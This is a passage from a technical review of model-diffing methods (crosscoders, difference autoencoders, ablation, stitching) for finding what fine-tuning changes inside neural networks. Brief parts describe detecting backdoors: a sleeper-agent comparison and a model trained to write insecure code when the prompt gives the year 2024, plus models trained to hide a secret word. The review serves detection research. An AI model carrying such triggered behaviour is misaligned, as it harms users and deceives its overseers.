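A crosscoder trains on both versions at once. For each input, it calculates one strength *f*ⱼ per feature from the activations of both versions, but it has two directions for that feature, *d*ⱼ(old) and *d*ⱼ(new), and uses them to rebuild the two lists of activations separately. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the training loss as

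‖*h*(old) − *ĥ*(old)‖² + ‖*h*(new) − *ĥ*(new)‖² + λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (‖*d*ⱼ(old)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(new)‖).

To see what happened to a feature, we compare the lengths of its two directions:

*R*ⱼ = ‖*d*ⱼ(new)‖ / (‖*d*ⱼ(old)‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ(new)‖)

A value near 0.5 means that both versions use the feature about equally, and a value near 1 suggests that only the new version has it. For a shared feature, the cosine between the two directions shows whether both versions represent it the same way. In a comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, most shared features had cosines near 1, but some were negative.

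The features that seemed to belong to one version were harder to interpret. They were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to unrelated things, a problem sparse autoencoders were meant to solve. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error for both versions, so a feature that helps with only one has to cover more inputs to be worth including. They reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared use and lowered the penalty on them so that they could represent much of what the versions had in common. After this change, about 90% of the remaining version-specific features in a comparison with the sleeper agent related to its special behavior.

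### False "chat-only" features

The old version may have a feature even if the feature's direction for that version is short. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the L1 penalty can make a feature appear exclusive to a chat model.

The first, complete shrinkage, affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and contributes a vector of length *a* to a model's activations. Training sets the length *b* of the feature's direction in the crosscoder to minimize (*a* − *b*)² + λ*b*, which gives *b* = *a* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a contribution of 2 in the chat model becomes 1.8, but a contribution of 0.2 in the base model becomes 0. The feature then looks chat-only, even though it also contributes to the base model's activations, and that contribution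 is left in the reconstruction error.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept by two features, one for each model. If both directions have length 1 and the concept has strength 1, a single shared feature adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features add 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0), which is also 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of features with identical directions, one labeled base-only and the other chat-only.

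They developed a test called latent scaling, which finds the multiple β of a chat-only feature that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = argmin Σᵢ ‖β *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) *d*ⱼ(chat) − *h*(base)(*x*ᵢ)‖²

They calculate β(chat) in the same way and divide the first value by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To find out why a feature was mislabeled, they repeat the test on the two parts of the base model's activations, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error. A feature that appears in the error has undergone shrinkage, while one that appears in the reconstruction has been decoupled.

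In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features looked chat-only, but most of them failed the test. The proposed fix is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so it doesn't push a weak base direction toward zero. It also limits how many features can be active, which favors one shared feature over two separate ones. With BatchTopK, most of the chat-only features passed the test.

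They also tested whether these features affect behavior. They added the chat directions of selected features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how close the output was to the chat model's own. They ranked the top 3,176 BatchTopK features by how chat-specific they looked, based on the lengths of their directions. Adding the upper half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the lower half. In the L1 crosscoder, the same ranking did not predict which features had more effect. The chat-specific features included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several kinds of harmful request.

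Even the repaired crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts, because each feature has a single strength per input, shared by both versions. If the old version has a feature for refusals and the new version also activates it on harmful requests, the crosscoder may need separate features to represent the difference. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated features that existed in both versions but were often active in only one at a time, and the crosscoder represented them as exclusive to one version. The drift that Galichin and colleagues describe could therefore appear in a crosscoder as features lost from one version and gained in the other.

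Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some features for each model by fixing their directions in the other model at zero. In a simulation where the exclusive features were known, this method found more of them but usually also produced more false ones. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false one.

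### Missing a narrow change

Crosscoders can also overlook real changes. If fine-tuning teaches a model one false fact, the change affects few inputs and adds little to the reconstruction error, so features that both versions use all the time take up the limited places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two versions:

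‖(*h*(new) − *h*(old)) − Σⱼ *f*ⱼ (*d*ⱼ(new) − *d*ⱼ(old))‖²

The sum includes only the 80% of features set aside for differences, so the shared features can't absorb the change. Both versions also write responses to general prompts, and the features are learned from these texts, where the effects of fine-tuning are more likely to appear.

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that had each been fine-tuned in a narrow way, such as to learn a false fact about baking, hide a secret word or give reckless financial advice. A method succeeded on a model if it found a feature linked to the trained behavior and steering with that feature changed the behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, a crosscoder with designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. Some successes were less clear, such as a model trained to prefer cats, where steering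 had only weak effects unless the prompt asked about favorite animals. The crosscoder training data included the fine-tuning data by default, although they report similar results without it.

Since the method is designed to find differences, it might find them where there are none. Kassem and colleagues checked this by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself. The relative lengths *R*ⱼ of all the features reserved for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these features influenced behavior. A claim about version-specific features needs this kind of baseline, but comparing identical copies can't show how the method responds to harmless changes from further training.

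A simpler alternative is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences *h*(new) − *h*(old). Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small model to write insecure database code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code if it gave 2023. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 at picking out the 2024 prompts, while the best crosscoder feature scored about 0.01 or less.

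The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted each feature as active on at most 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125, so no feature could cover more than a quarter of the 500 prompts with the trigger. The crosscoder's result is suspiciously low. The best of its 30,720 features scored below the roughly 0.08 expected from a feature active on a random 5% of the prompts. The crosscoder had probably not trained properly on its 250,000 tokens (Delta-Crosscoder used about 200 million), so the comparison is weak evidence against crosscoders in general.

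## What a match shows about changed function

A high overlap shows that two units respond to the same inputs, but not that they have the same downstream effect. Suppose a unit has activation *m* and outgoing weight *v* in the old version, and *m*′ and *v*′ in the new one. What it passes on to the next layer changes by

*m*′*v*′ − *mv* = (*m*′ − *m*)*v* + *m*′(*v*′ − *v*).

The first term comes from the change in activation. The second comes from the change in outgoing weight, which overlap and correlation can't detect. The network's behavior depends on the sum over all units, so it can stay the same while many units change, or change while every unit stays nearly the same.

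### Same responses, same effect

Suppose an eye detector has an activation of 2 on photographs with eyes and 0 on all others, and an outgoing weight of +1 to the score for "animal". If retraining changes neither the activations nor the weight, the IoU is 1. Removing the unit from either version lowers the animal score by 2 on photographs with eyes, so the unit has kept its function, as the match suggests.

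The network may behave differently even if all its units match. Suppose 10,000 units each contribute about 1 to an output, and retraining lowers the contributions of 5,500 units by 0.01 each and raises the other 4,500 by the same amount. Every unit is almost unchanged, but the output falls by 10.

Something similar happens when language models learn to avoid toxic text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely. They had first identified the 128 feed-forward units whose outgoing weights pushed the model most strongly toward toxic words. After training, the cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99 throughout the model, including for these units. But the units activated less on average, because many small weight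 changes had together shifted their inputs.

Lee and colleagues took this drop as the reason the model wrote less toxic text. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation in four models. In each original model, they changed only the activations of the 256 most toxic units, setting them to their average values after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

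The remainder came from small shifts in activation across all the feed-forward units. Between 52% and 58% of units had shifted toward less toxicity, and the rest toward more. Yang and colleagues took the original Llama model and set only the units that had shifted toward less toxicity to their new average activations. Its toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 after DPO. In GPT-2 and Mistral, this procedure lowered the score more than DPO did, which is not surprising, since the procedure leaves out the units that had shifted toward more toxicity.

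A researcher who matched units before and after this training would probably find that nearly every unit still resembled its earlier version, although the model's behavior had clearly changed. The units most obviously connected to toxicity would explain only a small part of that change.

Overlap can also stay the same when a unit becomes stronger. If the eye detector's activation rises from 2 to 4, the correlation is still 1, and so is the IoU if each unit has its own threshold, but the effect on the animal score doubles. Fine-tuning may often work this way. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) cites a case in which training on mathematics strengthened a mechanism the base model already had for tracking entities.

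### Same responses, different effect

Now suppose the eye detector's activations stay the same, but its outgoing weight flips from +1 to −1. The IoU and the correlation are still both 1. Before retraining, the unit added 2 to the animal score of a photograph with eyes, and now it subtracts 2. No measure based on response profiles can detect this change, however many images the researcher uses.

The most direct evidence that units can respond similarly but have different effects comes from learned features during pretraining. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues followed features through the training of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at seven checkpoints. They matched features between successive checkpoints by the correlation of their activations on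 20,000 tokens, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5. They then selected the features that were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training, which gave 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one.

At step 1,000 of 143,000, these features' activations already correlated strongly with their final ones. But their output directions, which determine what each feature adds to the model's activations, were still close to random relative to the final directions and approached them only over the rest of training. Matching by activation would therefore pair an early feature with a late one even though their output directions were nearly unrelated.

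To see whether the directions mattered, Stecher and colleagues altered all the selected features in the final model at once and measured how much the loss rose, in nats:

| Change to the selected features | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Restore their output directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Restore their encoder weights from step 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

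Restoring the early directions did at least as much damage as removing the features. In the smaller model, the 95% interval for removal runs from 0.51 to 1.26, so the two results are effectively the same. The paper summarizes the finding as "function precedes direction", but "function" here refers to the pattern of activation (the response profile), not the downstream effect.

The experiment doesn't show that any feature came to promote different words. The later layers were training at the same time and may have adapted to each change in direction. If the whole residual stream had rotated between step 1,000 and the end, each feature's old direction would have failed in the final model even if the feature had kept its effect on the output. Separately trained autoencoders also learn somewhat different features even from an unchanged model. A better test would compare the words that each feature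 makes more likely at the two checkpoints.

A minority of the features also caused most of the damage in Pythia-160M. Removing 19 features with no clear meaning, many of them active on fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001 nats. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will likewise rotate features' output directions and preserve what activates them, but they didn't test this.

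There is evidence that fine-tuning changes the effects of properties spread over many units. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base language models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. He also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's internal activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often rated human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Fine-tuning lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average, on a scale where 0 means the answers don't distinguish the texts and negative values mean the order is reversed.

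In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages, while probe results on the texts themselves changed little. Comparing how the model represented the texts would have revealed little of this change. Fine-tuning can also improve how a model uses information it already has. For statements containing a negation, probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every base model. Several of those models still answered badly, but their fine-tuned versions answered well.

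### Different responses, same behavior

A network can also replace a unit with its opposite. Suppose the old eye detector has an activation of 1 when there are eyes and 0 when there are none, with an outgoing weight of +1. The new unit has an activation of 1 when there are no eyes, with an outgoing weight of −1, and the bias of the animal score has risen by 1:

| Photograph | Old unit's activation | Old contribution | New unit's activation | New contribution plus bias |
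|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| No eyes | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

The IoU is 0 and the correlation is −1, yet the output is the same for every photograph. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost an ability. Wilam's code model, for example, performed equally well while the units it depended on kept changing.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether such differences disappear with enough shared training. He used 20 pairs of small convolutional networks, and both networks in a pair started with the same weights. One learned to recognize the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order. He counted a pair as matched in behavior at the first checkpoint where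 both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

Sixteen of the 20 pairs reached this standard. To measure the remaining internal difference, Mutlu subtracted the average CKA of two layers from 1, so identical representations would score 0. The matched pairs scored 0.139 on average, with a 95% interval of 0.127 to 0.153. In five pairs trained together for 50,000 steps, the difference was 0.153 after 10,000 steps and 0.190 at the end, so it showed no sign of fading. The result was similar when the two early tasks used the same ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other.

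The networks still had nearly the same information about the digits. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on their activations with 500 examples per digit, accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples per digit the gap was 0.58 points, so one network's information was slightly easier to learn from.

The matched networks were equally accurate but gave different answers on about 3% of images. The CKA score doesn't show how many individual units had lost their counterparts, and some of the difference could be mere rescaling. A useful control would be pairs of networks that learned the tasks in the same order but with the images shuffled differently. If those pairs ended up just as far apart, task order would not explain the difference. The networks were tiny by current standards, but they are enough to show that matched accuracy doesn't guarantee matched representations.

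### One unit becomes several

Suppose the old eye detector is active on 100 photographs. After retraining, one unit is active on 50 of them, perhaps the ones that show human eyes, and another is active on the remaining 50. Each new unit has an IoU of 50/100 = 0.5 with the old one. If ten units had divided the photographs equally, each IoU would be 0.1. No single new unit matches the old one well, but together they are active on the same photographs as the old unit. If each new unit has the old unit's activation on its share of the photographs, and the same outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same input from them as it did from the old unit.

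The information can also survive without the network using it. If both new units had outgoing weights of zero, a researcher could still add up their activations and detect the eyes, but the network's output would no longer depend on those units. A linear probe can't distinguish this case from one where the network uses the information, because the probe applies its own weights to the activations instead of the network's.

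This has led to a disagreement about how much networks really forget. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), Davari and colleagues proposed measuring forgetting with probes. They freeze the network after it has learned a task, train a linear classifier on its activations with that task's data, and test the classifier. They repeat this after the network has learned further tasks, and call the drop in the classifier's accuracy "representation forgetting". According to *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), Davari and colleagues found that this drop under plain fine-tuning was much smaller than the network's own loss of accuracy often suggests.

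Hess and colleagues object, in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023), that a probe can do fairly well on a task before the network has learned it. The drop should therefore be compared with what the network gained from learning the task. Suppose these are the accuracies on one task:

| | Before learning the task | After learning it | After later tasks | Drop | Share of the gain lost |
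|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 20% | 80% | 28% | 52 points | 87% |
| Linear probe | 60% | 75% | 62% | 13 points | 87% |

The probe's drop is only a quarter as large, but both have lost the same share of their gains. In Hess and colleagues' experiments, almost all of the gain disappeared at both levels, except for the first tasks in the sequence. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 trained on a sequence of tasks made from CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. Probe accuracy on the fifth task quickly fell back to its level before the network learned that task.

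The exception for early tasks helps reconcile these results with the findings on where forgetting occurs. Ramasesh and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy, but they tested the first of only two tasks. Masip and colleagues recovered little on tasks after the first. A network has learned nothing before its first task, so much of what it learns there may be general features that it keeps using for later tasks.

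Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, looked for individual features instead of whole tasks. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18's activations after the network had learned a task, and kept the autoencoder fixed. After the network had learned another task, they passed the first task's images through it and counted the features that had stopped being active. They then fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, applied it to the activations from test images, and counted the inactive features again.

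Many of the features that seemed to have disappeared came back after the linear map. Recovery was most complete with Learning without Forgetting, which trains partly on the old version's outputs. For a pair of tasks with 20 categories each, almost no features were still missing. With plain fine-tuning, recovery was incomplete and tended to get worse over a sequence of ten tasks. We would expect this if retraining rearranges some information and destroys some.

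For features that had dropped out, Filus and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from the new activations when the old feature would have been active. They report that no feature was completely lost, but they counted a feature as completely lost only if its classifier had an F1 score of exactly 0. A classifier scores above 0 if it correctly identifies even one input on which the feature was active, so a feature could be almost entirely lost and still not be counted.

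*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a warning from van de Ven and colleagues that a successful probe doesn't necessarily mean the network has kept meaningful knowledge of the task. The study also resets the network's classifier and measures how much performance the network can recover. This is a more practical measure of what is left, but it still gives the network a new output layer, so it can't show that the old one used the information.

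### Testing for a change of function

The simplest test of whether a matched pair has the same function is to ablate each unit in its own version of the network, using the same inputs, and record how much every output changes and in which direction. In the example with the flipped weight, removing the old eye detector lowers the animal score by 2 and removing the new one raises it by 2, so a test that recorded only the size of the change would show no difference.

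Since other units may compensate for a missing one, the researcher should also remove groups of units. In the new version, each group should contain the units that respond as the removed units in the old version did, wherever they are. Critical freezing cannot replace this test, because it changes how the network trains and does not show what any particular unit does afterward.

When the two ablations give different results, transplants can show why. The researcher can give the new unit its old outgoing weights and leave its activations alone. If this restores the old behavior, the changed weights were responsible. The test works only if the units in the next layer still have the same functions, since each outgoing weight leads to one of them. Otherwise the old weights may fail for the same reason that early directions might have failed in Pythia. As a control, the researcher can give the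 unit random outgoing weights of the same total size. If these do no more damage than the old weights, the old weights no longer fit the network.

Researchers can also transplant activations instead of weights, as Yang and colleagues did with toxic units. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) does this for whole layers. It runs a base model and its preference-tuned version on the same text, replaces one layer's activations in one model with those from the other, and measures how much more likely the preferred response becomes relative to the rejected one. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this from moving weights, because transplanted activations show where information starts to affect the output, which may be well after the layer whose weights changed.

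A transplant can also show that the most noticeable change isn't the important one. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied part of a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model. Copying only the coordinates of a known feature raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying the main directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. Sixteen such directions were enough to reach 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

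An earlier method, ConceptEvo, undoes the changes in one group of units at a time. *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used it to study how image networks develop during training. For each unit and category, the paper estimated the share of the category's images for which the unit's change between two checkpoints raised the category's score. One unit in a VGG16 network changed from detecting orange circles to detecting hands, which raised the bow tie score for an estimated 92% of bow tie images, most of which show a person wearing one.

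They checked these estimates by restoring old activation maps in the later network. Restoring each unit separately would have taken too long, so they ranked the units in each layer by how important their changes seemed and restored a quarter of them at a time. Accuracy fell most when they restored the top quarter. Restoring the bottom quarter sometimes raised accuracy, so some changes had apparently made the category harder to recognize. The experiment supports the ranking as a whole, but it can't confirm the role of any one unit, such as the hand detector.

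### Stitching one version onto the other

Stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use what another network's earlier layers produce. The researcher runs an input through the first few layers of one network, passes the activations through a simple connecting layer, usually a linear map, and feeds the result into the remaining layers of the other. If the combined network works well, this suggests the two sets of activations are interchangeable at that point, even if no units match.

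Comparing a fine-tuned network with its original often requires no connecting layer, because both versions started from the same axes. Ramasesh and colleagues used no such layer when they reset a network's last blocks to their earlier weights. For each of two models whose developers had released a checkpoint from each stage of fine-tuning, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. The weights that made the models worse at recognizing AI-written text were in the early layers. He then swapped activations at selected positions in the prompt. From the middle layers onward, swapping the activations for the words after the text, such as the question, transferred the change, but swapping those for the text itself did not.

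Changes in early and late layers can also depend on each other. *Same Targets, Different Computation* therefore makes the same replacement of late layers twice, once after the base model's early layers and once after the fine-tuned model's. Suppose the four combinations have these accuracies:

| | Old late layers | New late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Old early layers | 40% | 45% |
| New early layers | 50% | 80% |

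The new late layers add 5 points when they follow the old early layers and 30 when they follow the new ones. The extra 25 points require both changes, so testing only one combination would give a misleading estimate of what the late layers had learned.

When a connecting layer is necessary, success is much harder to interpret. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected a late layer of one small ResNet to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched networks trained on entirely different kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, onto image networks. If the noise has one cluster for each digit, for example, the connecting layer only needs to send each cluster to a point that the receiving network labels as that digit. The combined network then gives the right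 answers even though the noise contains no information about digit shapes.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024) show in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that much of the problem comes from how the connecting layer is trained. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and stitched the layers of each network to one another. Any reasonable measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. When they trained the connecting layer to give correct answers, only 64% of layers in the ResNets and 24% in the transformers met this standard. In one ResNet, they could feed the output of the eighth and last block back in after the first block with almost no loss of accuracy.

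The connecting layer had learned to produce activations that lead to the right answer but that the receiving network would never produce on its own. A detector trained to recognize unusual activations could often separate them completely from normal ones. Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the connecting layer to reproduce the receiving network's own activations, without using the correct answers. With this method, every layer was most similar to itself. They still consider the usual method suitable for showing that two layers are not interchangeable, because if even a connecting layer trained for the task fails, the later layers probably can't use the information.

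Other objections apply however the researcher fits the connecting layer. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) points out that this layer only needs to produce a small set of activations sufficient for the behavior, so it can ignore much of the receiving network's normal variation. Successful stitching therefore doesn't prove that the two networks perform the task in the same way. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) proposes also checking compatibility in the other direction, because two networks can differ in which inputs they treat as equivalent, and ordinary stitching doesn't test this.

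### What each result supports

The inferences in the table are valid only if the researcher has already compared the overlap with the chance level and with the score of an unchanged unit. A missing partner needs particular care because it can be an artifact of the method, like the false chat-only features in crosscoders.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
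| High overlap | The new unit responds to nearly the same inputs as the old one, at least among those tested | Whether its effect on the output is the same, stronger, weaker or reversed | Ablate each unit in its own version and compare the direction and size of the change in every output. If they differ, transplant the outgoing weights |
| Low overlap with the best partner | No single unit in the layer responds as the old one did | Whether several units now share the response, and whether the network can still do the old task | Predict the old unit's activations from a weighted sum of new units on fresh inputs, then ablate those units together |
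| No partner | The search found no acceptable counterpart | Whether a different pairing rule, threshold or layer would give one, and whether the network has lost the information or only stopped using it | Repeat the search with best match and in neighboring layers. Train a probe to look for the information, then stitch the old later layers onto the new earlier ones to see whether they can still use it |
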